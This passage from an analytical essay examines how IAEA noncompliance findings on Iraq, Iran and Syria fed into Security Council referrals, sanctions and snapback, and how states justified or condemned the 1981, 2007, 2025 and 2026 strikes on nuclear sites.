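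The invasion would almost certainly have happened without the Council's finding of material breach. Congress had authorised it in October 2002, a month before resolution 1441, and the US defence secretary said publicly that American forces could manage without British ones. Goldschmidt writes in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018) that the Americans invaded "on the pretext" that Iraq still had a weapons programme. The Council's finding also seems to have been a pretext for the United States, but it played a real part in allowing Britain to join the invasion.

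Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when no body had found Iraq in breach of any obligation. In September 1996 the United States fired cruise missiles at Iraqi air defences after Iraqi troops entered a Kurdish city, although the Security Council had not declared that move a breach. States evidently do not need a finding of breach to carry out limited strikes. There is no close match for a full invasion to disarm a state, so these cases cannot show whether Britain's need for a finding was typical.

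## Referral and sanctions: Iran from 2003 to 2026

Iraq's special duties came from a ceasefire it accepted after losing a war. Iran had not lost a war, and in 2003 it had the same obligations to the IAEA as any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. By the end of 2006 the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, forbidden other states to sell it enrichment equipment, and frozen the assets of its atomic energy organisation.

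### How a request became an order

In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had for years failed to declare imported uranium, enrichment tests and experiments in separating plutonium. The Board did not yet vote on noncompliance because Britain, France and Germany (the E3) were negotiating with Iran. Iran suspended enrichment during the talks, a step the Board described as voluntary, not legally required. Langenbach explains in an issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that the E3 wanted "objective guarantees" against military use and urged Iran to give up enrichment altogether. Iran answered that Article IV of the NPT gave it a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

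The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to a tally in IAEA (2005). The finding rested on failures "as detailed in" the IAEA report of November 2003, so the evidence was almost two years old, but the state of the negotiations had changed. ElBaradei said in *Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on Iran* that the timing of a report to the Council would also depend on the talks and on Iran's cooperation.

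Iran resumed enrichment research in January 2006, and on 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3 to refer the case, as RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution* records. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, now voted in favour. India voted for both resolutions while it was negotiating a nuclear deal with Washington, and the American ambassador in Delhi had warned publicly that opposing the referral could kill the deal, so support for the referral did not rest only on the inspectors' findings.

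In the referral resolution, the Board called it "necessary" for Iran to suspend enrichment again. It also wanted access to individuals, purchasing records and military workshops, which by its own account went "beyond the formal requirements" of Iran's agreements. Iran had no legal duty to take any of these steps, but in paragraph 2 of the resolution, reproduced in IAEA (2006), the Board asked ElBaradei to tell the Council that "these steps are required of Iran by the Board". He wrote to New York the same day.

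On 31 July 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1696 under Article 40 of the UN Charter "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA", and gave Iran until the end of August to comply. Only Qatar voted against. Article 25 of the Charter requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, so the suspension, which the Board could only request, became a legal duty.

### Enrichment as a violation

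Article IV makes the "inalienable right" depend on a state keeping its promise not to build weapons, and does not mention enrichment. Iran reads the right as covering every stage of making fuel, while American governments have denied that it extends to enrichment as such. Resolution 1696 made the dispute largely irrelevant in law, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter a state's obligations under the Charter override its rights and duties under other treaties.

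Iran could therefore satisfy its safeguards agreement and still violate a Security Council order by enriching uranium at a plant it had declared to the IAEA, with inspectors visiting and cameras running. Most of its enrichment after 2006 took place at such plants and violated the Council's orders.

Iran argued that the order was unlawful because the Council had never expressly determined under Article 39 that the country's nuclear programme threatened the peace. The resolutions indeed contain no such express determination. However, the objection is better as a criticism of the drafting than as a reason to disobey, because the Council had invoked Articles 40 and 41, which it can use only once it has identified such a situation, and few governments doubted that it meant to bind Iran.

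The order to suspend enrichment also changed why the Council was punishing Iran. In August 2007 Iran agreed a timetable with the IAEA for answering the agency's outstanding questions, and by February 2008 inspectors considered nearly all of them settled, apart from documents that pointed to weapons research. But the Council tightened sanctions the next month because Iran was still enriching uranium. By then, even a full explanation of the failures reported in 2003 would not have ended the case.

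### What the sanctions permitted

| Resolution | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Orders Iran to suspend enrichment; no sanctions |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Bans sensitive nuclear and missile supplies; freezes the assets of 10 organisations and 12 people |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Bans Iranian arms exports; freezes more assets, including those of Bank Sepah |
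| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Calls on states to inspect suspicious cargo carried by two Iranian companies |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Bans sales of heavy weapons to Iran; extends inspections to all suspicious cargo; orders seizure of banned goods |

A sixth resolution, 1835 of September 2008, restated these demands without adding sanctions.

The Council introduced the binding measures in all four sanctions resolutions with the words "Acting under Article 41", the article on measures short of armed force. In the preamble to resolution 1929 it added that nothing in the text "compels States" to exceed its scope, "including the use of force or the threat of force". This clause does not forbid force, but it is not an authorisation like the one the Council gave against Iraq in 1990. Russia had insisted on the limits with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind.

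The cargo clauses of Resolution 1929 called on states to search ships in their own ports if they had reasonable grounds to suspect banned goods on board. On the high seas, a navy could search a ship only with the consent of the state whose flag the ship flew.

American and European sanctions cited the Security Council's resolutions but went much further. In July 2010 the US Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they helped anyone whose assets the UN had frozen. A bank in Dubai or Frankfurt that served someone on the UN list therefore risked a penalty that the Council had never approved.

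The European Union, which bought about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, banned Iranian oil in January 2012. The Security Council had never restricted Iran's oil sales, but it had noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work in the preamble to resolution 1929. The EU cited that remark to justify its embargo, so the Council's text clearly helped license a sanction that the Council itself had not imposed.

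Other pressures also pushed Europe toward an oil embargo. In 2009 Western governments revealed a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow. In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence of past weapons research, and many governments feared that Israel would attack if sanctions failed. Still, the EU had earlier refused to treat Iran as a rogue, and it's hard to imagine all its members accepting an embargo on America's word alone.

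The United States did not need a noncompliance finding to impose its own sanctions. In 2018 President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored American sanctions, including those on oil, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. European governments objected, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they depended on access to American banks and risked losing it. The findings of 2005 and 2006 mattered much more for sanctions that other governments had to adopt willingly than for those the United States could enforce by threatening foreign companies.

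### Snapback

The 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and the Council endorsed it in resolution 2231. The relief depended on an IAEA report confirming that Iran had taken the agreed steps (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The earlier resolutions would then end.

The governments that had built up the sanctions worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. The snapback procedure prevented this. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old resolutions applied again. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return. This was the same device as the reverse veto that kept the export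 ban on Iraq in place, except that here the Council designed it openly.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal, and the Council took no action on the American notice. So snapback was automatic only if Council members accepted that the state invoking it had the right to do so.

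On 28 August 2025 the E3 sent their own notice, seven weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against. A Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed the decision by six months failed by the same margin a week later. The six earlier resolutions took effect again on 28 September, and the EU restored its oil and banking sanctions the next day.

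The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the E3 cited Iran's violations of the 2015 deal as their reason for restoring UN sanctions. Iran had enriched far beyond the agreed limits, which was sufficient grounds under resolution 2231. The Board's noncompliance finding of June 2025 may have helped the E3 make their case, but the resolution did not require it.

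Russia, China and Iran consider the snapback invalid and the restored sanctions void. They argue that the United States broke the deal first and that the E3 then failed to deliver the promised economic benefits, so neither could invoke a remedy under it. They also argue that the E3 did not complete the deal's dispute procedure. In their view, the matter ended when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* reports that the three governments repeated this position to the Board.

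The argument about expiry depends on the notice being invalid, since a valid notice brought the sanctions back three weeks before the expiry date. The complaint about broken promises is stronger. International courts have held that a state which disowns its obligations under an agreement may lose its rights under it, and in 2023 the E3 kept some sanctions that the deal had scheduled to end. But under resolution 2231 the test is only what the notifying participant believes, and the resolution gives no one the job of checking whether that participant has kept its own commitments. Its drafters wanted a procedure that Russia and China could not block, so a reading that lets them block it by objecting is hard to accept. Most of the Council also supported the E3, which was not true for the Americans in 2020.

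### The Board returns to the file

Support for the Board's resolutions on Iran was widest in 2011, when Russia and China also voted in favor. It had fallen by at least a third by the time the Board made its second finding of noncompliance.

| Board vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | First noncompliance finding | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | First referral | 27 | 3 | 5 |
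| November 2011 | Concern over possible weapons research | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| June 2020 | Call for access to undeclared sites | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| June 2025 | Second noncompliance finding | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Reports on the restored resolutions | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Finding recalled, access demanded | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Second referral | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The three most recent votes are the easiest to compare because the same 35 states sat on the Board for all of them, as the General Conference elects new members each September after the Board has met. Four more states voted in favour in September 2026 than in November 2025, and four fewer abstained. Chile and Peru were not listed as co-sponsors in June 2026 but were in September. Governments evidently became more willing to condemn Iran as it kept inspectors out, though they also knew that a referral was unlikely to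 lead to anything that would hurt their trade.

On 2 July 2025, after the first Israeli and American attacks, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart, but Iran announced it would suspend the arrangement once the UN sanctions returned. On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions as well as its safeguards agreement. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) lists Russia, China and Niger as voting against. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had not taken any of the agreed steps by then.

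The text of the November resolution, which the IAEA released that day, reflects both sides of the long dispute over enrichment. In one paragraph of the preamble the Board reaffirms the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and in another it recalls Iran's duty to suspend all enrichment. Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching because the attacks had wrecked its plants, but inspectors could not check this claim.

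In June 2026 Grossi reported to the Board, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that inspectors could check very little in Iran. Of the 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location that Iran had declared, they had entered only the Bushehr power station during the reporting period. They could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was, how much of it remained or how many centrifuges Iran had. Before the attacks the stockpile had weighed almost 9,900 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran had also told inspectors about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but had not given its precise location.

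### What the Board referred in September 2026

Press accounts of the referral differ on what Iran had done wrong. ABC News carried a report that Iran had failed to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) emphasised that inspectors had lacked access to key facilities since the attacks. The Arms Control Association wrote that the Board had found Iran in noncompliance in June 2026 because inspectors lacked this access.

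The resolutions themselves are clearer. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the operative paragraph, in which the Board asks Grossi to report "this resolution and the previously adopted resolutions" to the Council, and identifies the earlier ones as those of June 2025 and June 2026. Only the June 2025 resolution makes an original finding, which concerns undeclared sites. The June 2026 resolution, which has the same title as Grossi's report (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), only "recalls" that finding in paragraph 2. In paragraph 3, the Board regrets that Iran has failed to remedy its noncompliance, "including" by withholding information and access concerning declared material.

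The referral therefore rests on the undeclared sites, and the Board treats the lack of access to the bombed plants as a failure to remedy the earlier noncompliance. It links the two with the word "including". Access to the plants would not explain uranium traces at sites that Iran never declared, so the Board was adding a new complaint to an old finding, without voting on whether the new one was itself noncompliance. It could have held that vote, and Grossi had called the lack of access "a matter of compliance".

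The old finding supplied the legal basis for the referral but does not explain its timing, since the Board had already waited more than a year to act on it. In September, the sponsors argued that Iran had responded to the June resolution by preventing all inspections. Without the access dispute, the Board might well have put off the referral again.

### Iran's reply

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as saying that the so-called noncompliance stems from the American and Israeli strikes. The strikes cannot have caused the noncompliance finding, which predates them.

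Iran's reply is stronger on the complaint about access. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and pointed out that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He relied on Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which excuses a state when performance has become impossible, and Article 62, which does so when circumstances have changed fundamentally.

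Both grounds are narrow. Article 61 requires that something indispensable to the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and a temporary impossibility suspends a duty only while it lasts. Article 62 requires a change that radically transforms what the state still has to do. Najafi also insisted that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

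The four sponsors responded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026). They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's view that no current "technical or nuclear safety reason" kept inspectors out. They also repeated Grossi's position that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

That answer omits the most obvious danger, which was more bombing. American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the vote, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan in response. Iran also has a reason to withhold details of its uranium. In November the Board had asked for the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of the material, in reports that would also go to the Security Council. The United States, which had bombed three of Iran's nuclear sites and was threatening to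 attack again, would read them. Inspectors could verify the material without including its exact locations in their reports.

The attacks explain only part of Iran's conduct. The June 2025 attacks left thirteen of the declared facilities undamaged, yet by September 2026 Iran had shut inspectors out of all thirteen for three months. The IAEA had offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant on paper at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not accept. When Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement, it blamed a vote in Vienna rather than the attacks. It had stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants in February 2021, more than four years before the first attack.

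### A finding before a divided Council

After the 2006 referral, the Council turned the Board's requests into binding orders, which Russia and China helped to write. By September 2026 those orders already existed, at least for governments that accept snapback, and Grossi was already sending his reports to New York. The sponsors said the resolution served "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the IAEA Statute.

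On 17 September, eight days after the referral, a veto blocked a draft resolution on the sanctions panel, a group of experts that the Council first set up in 2010 to investigate violations of the sanctions. Such a panel traces smuggled parts and names the companies that sold them, so governments can ignore the sanctions more easily without one. The Council met on Iran again in late October, but it cannot impose new measures while Russia and China maintain their position.

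Even in these conditions, European governments can cite a finding to keep their own sanctions in place, and making one protects the Board's credibility with other states that might consider shutting out inspectors. But Iran can also use a vote as a reason to withdraw cooperation, as it did in November 2025, and the Council can no longer punish it for doing so. Little cooperation was lost then, because Iran had not carried out the Cairo agreement. In late September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so the return of inspectors depends on negotiations.

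Because the Council is blocked, each government decides for itself what the finding justifies. *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, recommends that the United States continue its naval blockade if Iran does not cooperate. A blockade is a military measure under the Charter, and the restored resolutions do not even let a navy search a ship on the high seas without its flag state's consent.

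## Strikes justified as self-defence: Iraq 1981, Syria 2007, Iran 2025 and 2026

The United States and Israel used force against Iran without waiting for a referral. Israel bombed the country for twelve days in June 2025, the United States joined on the 22nd, and together they began a larger war on 28 February 2026. Both times they claimed self-defence, which does not legally require a noncompliance finding. The finding of 12 June 2025 could still have made the attacks easier for other governments to accept. Israel had no such finding to cite when it bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

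### Iraq and Syria: no finding to cite

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs and that waiting any longer would have been suicidal. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which "strongly condemns the military attack by Israel in clear violation of the Charter" and calls on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats. After the 2025 attack, Iran's ambassador to the UN, Iravani (2025), quoted these words to the Council in *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*.

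Iraq's record with inspectors counted in its favour after the 1981 attack. In the preamble to resolution 487, the Council noted that Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA considered these safeguards to be working. It is therefore at least plausible that a bad record would weaken an attacked state's position.

The United States voted for the resolution. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), a legal critique by a former drafter of American Article 51 letters, Washington held at the time that one state's ability to harm another does not by itself justify defensive force. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the Council a narrower reason for the vote, which was that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

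Israel faced few consequences for the 1981 attack, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions. Castelli (2025) recounts in *Echoes of the Past* that the IAEA's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials for one session but defeated a motion to suspend its membership in September 1982, after American diplomats had lobbied delegates one by one and warned that the United States might withdraw from the agency's work.

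On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria complained to the UN about the intrusion into its airspace but denied that the building was a reactor, and cleared the site. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018 and sent the Council no Article 51 letter. The Council adopted nothing, and few governments protested. ElBaradei, however, criticised Israel for bombing the building before inspectors could examine it, and the United States for withholding its intelligence from the IAEA until April 2008.

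Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return to the site. The Board found Syria in noncompliance in June 2011, by 17 votes to 6, almost four years after the strike. The finding could not have helped Israel justify the attack at the time, but it supported the belief that the building had been a reactor.

Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was under a noncompliance finding when Israel attacked, so something else must explain why the Security Council condemned the first strike and ignored the second. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's Osirak reactor, whereas Syria had hidden its reactor from them. Israel also publicly claimed a right to bomb Osirak, which forced other governments to accept or reject the claim. It made no such claim in 2007, and Syria had its own reasons for not wanting a debate.

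### One sentence in Israel's letter

Four days into the June 2025 campaign, Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danon, sent the Security Council a letter from the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar (*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2025). It served as Israel's Article 51 letter, although Sa'ar did not name the article or use the term "self-defence". He wrote that Israel was "acting to defend its security and very existence".

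Sa'ar's main claim to the Council was that secret, "reliable intelligence" from recent months showed Iran speeding up clandestine work on nuclear weapons, and that this was the last chance to stop it. He also claimed that Iran planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years, and cited the hundreds it had fired at Israel in April and October 2024. Several paragraphs cover armed groups that Iran supports, such as Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction.

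Sa'ar's letter mentions the Board in one sentence, which accurately reports its recent decision that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. But the placement of that sentence is misleading. Just before it, Sa'ar describes secret efforts to develop nuclear weapons, and just after it he accuses Iran of responding to the finding with more enrichment "and other activities to obtain nuclear weapons". A reader who had not seen the resolution could easily think that the Board had confirmed Israel's intelligence. The Board had found only that Iran failed to cooperate over undeclared sites, and inspectors had seen no credible sign of a current undeclared weapons effort of the kind Iran once ran.

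Sa'ar also uses the finding to suggest a sequence in which the Board condemned Iran, Iran escalated, and Israel acted. Iran did announce new enrichment plans after the vote, and Israel attacked the next day. But *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith 2025), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the operation as "apparently long in the making", so Iran's announcement cannot explain the decision to attack. Israel's legal claim does not depend on the Board's finding either, and would have been the same if Sa'ar had not mentioned it.

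### What the American letters leave out

The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) does not mention the IAEA. Dorothy Shea, then the acting ambassador, wrote that the United States had bombed three nuclear sites in the collective self-defence of Israel and to protect American citizens and interests. She called Iran a "rogue regime" that had violated "the norms of civilized nations", which is close to the nineteenth-century test of civilisation that Simpson describes.

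Shea also withdrew the presumption of good faith. She saw "no basis to believe" Iran's claims of peaceful nuclear intentions, citing the regime's "lengthy record of internal and external atrocities and depredations". She did not use the inspectors' much more relevant evidence, although Grossi had just reported that several of Iran's explanations were not technically credible. The American case for treating Iran as an outlaw evidently did not depend on the Board.

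In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), sent ten days into the war, Ambassador Michael Waltz described the war as the latest stage of a conflict already under way. He said the United States was fighting to protect its forces, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and allies including Israel. Waltz called Iran "a uniquely dangerous actor" that was "gaming the international legal system", and accused it of refusing to give up its nuclear programme. He cited neither the IAEA nor any of the six Council resolutions that snapback had restored five months earlier.

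The silence about the resolutions is harder to explain than the silence about the Board, because the resolutions contained binding orders that Iran had violated for years. Perhaps the main order, to stop enriching uranium, had become awkward to cite. Just Security points out that shortly before the war the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said that Iran was "not enriching right now". Citing the resolutions would also have reminded Council members that they had chosen measures short of force.

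These omissions show that the finding was marginal to the legal case, but not whether it helped to win over governments and publics, who hear speeches and statements and mostly never read the letters. Lawyers draft an Article 51 letter to meet a legal test, which requires an armed attack and a necessary and proportionate response. A finding that Iran withheld cooperation from inspectors does very little to satisfy that test, so a careful drafter might leave it out even if diplomats were using it in every meeting.

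American speeches give the finding only slightly more attention. When the Council met after the strikes of 22 June, Shea (2025), in *Remarks by Ambassador Dorothy Shea at a UNSC Briefing*, argued self-defence without citing the finding. She mentioned "non-compliance" only at the end, in reply to a delegate who had accused the United States of hypocrisy, and she attributed the word to an IAEA report, though it came from the Board.

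The next day the American representative argued to the Board that nothing in the agency's Statute prevents states from taking legitimate steps in self-defence, as quoted by Iran's Mission to the IAEA in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In the passage Iran quotes, he did not cite the Board's finding as a reason to use force.

### Who cited the finding in the Council

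The Council first met on the afternoon of 13 June 2025, about a day after the Board's vote. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025), shows that neither Danon nor the American delegate mentioned the Board's finding. Danon said that Israel was turning to the Council "not for permission, but for recognition". He was almost explicitly asking for legitimation, and the finding could have supported his case. He instead cited IAEA reports that Iran had obstructed inspectors, and otherwise relied on Israeli intelligence and Iran's threats.

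Four other Council members cited it with approval or concern:

- **South Korea** noted that it was the first such finding against Iran in twenty years, then opposed any step that would inflame the conflict.
- **Denmark** treated it as proof of the dangerous course Iran was on, and insisted that diplomacy must prevail.
- **Panama** warned that nobody yet knew the practical extent of Iran's breaches or could draw firm conclusions from them.
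- **France** described the inspectors' assessment behind it as technical and impartial, and in the same speech affirmed Israel's right to protect itself.

Only the French ambassador came close to using the finding in Israel's favour, but did not link it to Israel's right to protect itself, and also called for restraint. The other speakers who cited the finding used it as a reason for Iran to negotiate. Greece also affirmed Israel's right to protect itself, but did not mention the Board.

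The finding did not sway the states that condemned Israel. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia called the attack illegal. Guyana said it contravened the principles of the Charter, and Kuwait, on behalf of the six Gulf monarchies, called it a "flagrant violation" of Iran's sovereignty. Several of these speakers stressed that the bombed plants were under IAEA safeguards, an objection also made after the Osirak strike. Algeria also applied the language of outlawry to Israel, calling its conduct "the behaviour of a rogue State" and objecting that it was outside the NPT.

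The American strikes received no more support. Galbraith found that only Israel clearly supported them at the meeting on 22 June, while Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were legal.

### Legitimate but not legal

Outside the Council, Western leaders were more willing to excuse the attacks. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Castelli reports that about half the EU's member states did the same, while others questioned whether the attacks were legal. The EU as a whole, according to Castelli, expressed its "deepest concern" without calling them unlawful. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Israel was "doing the dirty work for all of us". NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, did not think the American strikes violated international law.

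President Emmanuel Macron distinguished the legitimacy of the strikes from their legality, which most of these leaders had conflated. In Oslo on 23 June, according to AFP's *French president says US strikes on Iran not legal* (2025), he said one could see "legitimacy in neutralising nuclear structures in Iran given the objectives we share", but added, "There is no legality in these strikes." Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took a similar position beside him. In 2000 an independent international commission had likewise called NATO's bombing over Kosovo illegal but legitimate.

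Macron's reason was the shared objective of keeping Iran from getting a bomb, which he had held for years. The Board's finding may have contributed to his view, since a French diplomat had cited it in the Council ten days before. But he did not give it as his reason, and the G7 leaders did not mention it in their statement. *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025), an article for the International Bar Association, describes a joint British, French and German statement as justifying the American attacks in similar terms. It quotes critics who think such statements defend the aim of the strikes rather than the means.

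One speaker in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, made the outlaw argument unusually directly, calling Iran a repeat offender and arguing that a country that tramples on every rule of international law cannot also claim its protection. The speaker cited Iran's detention of French citizens and its enrichment beyond the agreed limits. The argument is legally wrong, because the Charter's ban on force has no exception for repeat offenders. The French government did not adopt it. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, told the chamber that France had neither supported nor joined Israel's operations and saw no military solution.

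The war of 2026 is a rough test of how much the finding did to make force more acceptable to allies. By the time the war began, the finding had stood for eight months, UN sanctions were back in force for the governments that accepted snapback, and inspectors had been unable to enter the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025. Macron was nonetheless less supportive of the attackers than in 2025. Naharnet's *Macron says US, Israel acted 'outside international law' in Iran strikes* quotes him as saying that France "cannot approve of" the operations, though he still gives Iran the main blame, citing its nuclear programme, its allied armed groups and its shooting of protesters. According to Just Security, Spain restricted military cooperation with the United States, as Britain did at first.

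The 2026 war was also far larger, and Colombia's delegate told the Council that no state may attack another to change its regime. The war's scale and perceived aim could explain the cooler reception even if the noncompliance finding had helped a little. This suggests that allies pay more attention to what an attacker does than to its evidence against the target.

The United Nations' summary of that meeting, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*, records Israel's delegate as saying that Iran had fortified its nuclear plants instead of admitting inspectors, and had violated sanctions. Russia's delegate answered that IAEA reports had never indicated that Iran might be developing nuclear weapons, ignoring the agency's report of November 2011.

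The Gulf monarchies changed their position most, because of Iranian attacks rather than any noncompliance finding. In June 2025 they condemned Israel. In February 2026 Bahrain told the Security Council on their behalf that they held Iran "fully responsible" for firing missiles that day at American bases on their territory.

### Did the IAEA supply a pretext?

Iran accuses the IAEA of preparing the ground for the June 2025 attacks. Its foreign minister, Araghchi, called the agency and Grossi "fully responsible for this sordid state of affairs", and President Pezeshkian told Macron that the agency had issued false reports. Both remarks appear in a commentary by RUSI, a British defence institute, titled *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*. In the Council, Russia accused Western governments of whipping up hostility to Iran for months and said their resolution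 had given Israel an "illusion of permissiveness".

The evidence for the charge is mostly circumstantial. Israel attacked the day after the vote and then cited the finding to the Council. The United States, which joined the attacks, had proposed the resolution with Britain, France and Germany, and an earlier Board resolution had asked Grossi for the report. According to Masumy and Malakouti's *The Erosion of Authority*, Israel and the United States publicly welcomed the noncompliance resolution and then bypassed the diplomatic process it was part of. Iran adds that Grossi failed to condemn the bombing.

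Iran also argues that the attackers had no factual basis for the strikes. In the Iranian UN Mission's *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), the ambassador told the Council that Grossi's latest report established neither a breach of safeguards nor any diversion, and that the American government had invoked the nuclear threat as a pretext. Talks with the United States were due to resume on 15 June, two days after Israel attacked.

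Iran's argument that Grossi's report found no breach and no diversion is hard to reconcile with its accusation against him. A report without those findings would be a weak pretext, and Iran can hardly call the same report both false and proof of its innocence. Iran also understates what the report found. RUSI points out that Grossi's staff described some of Iran's conduct as "contrary to its obligations".

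Israel's own plans make the timing look less suspicious. Galbraith writes that Israel had put off the attack because the United States was negotiating with Iran and because it hoped for American support. On the day of the attack, President Trump remarked that his sixty-day deadline for Iran to make a deal had just run out. The expired deadline explains the date at least as well as the vote in Vienna does. Israel may still have chosen to wait one more day for a finding when its aircraft were ready, but no public evidence shows that it did.

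The finding drew on repeated reports, under more than one Director General, in which inspectors had raised the same questions about undeclared material. RUSI's commentator is therefore unconvinced by the charge that the agency's conclusions were political, although she has previously accused Grossi of being too forward on some questions. She also concedes that Iran has a point about the Board, where governments introduced the resolution and passed it on a divided vote.

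Grossi did not act like an accomplice after the attack. On 13 June he told the Council that nuclear facilities must not be attacked under any circumstances. He reminded members that the Board's resolution supported a diplomatic solution, and cited General Conference resolutions under which an attack on peaceful nuclear plants violates the Charter. Iran seems to have wanted him to say outright that Israel had broken the law, and he did not.

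The charge is weak against Grossi and his inspectors but stronger against the governments that proposed the resolution, because an Israeli attack was an open possibility and they had some reason to expect Israel to quote the result. Yet postponing the vote for that reason could have let a state control the Board's calendar by threatening to attack, and Iran would have escaped a finding that the evidence supported. The governments could have reduced the risk without giving anything up by including in the resolution the inspectors' statement that they saw no credible sign of a current undeclared programme.

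The accusation has done damage, whatever its merits. RUSI's commentator fears that other states will conclude that openness to inspectors helps their enemies choose targets or justify attacks. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025, Iran circulated a draft resolution condemning the strikes as a clear violation of international law, then withdrew it at the last minute. Castelli cites press reports that the United States had threatened to cut its funding to the IAEA if the draft passed, a warning similar to the one it gave delegates in 1982.

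### Lawyers' verdicts

Lawyers mostly judged the June 2025 attacks unlawful, but they disagreed about when a state may strike first. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame, whom Mekay interviewed, holds that a pre-emptive strike violates international law unless the Council has authorised it. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association accepts self-defence against an imminent attack under strict conditions, and thinks the attacker must produce enough evidence to show they are met. Israel kept most of its intelligence secret. A group of UN human rights experts called the attacks "a blatant act of aggression", and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also saw no legal basis for them.

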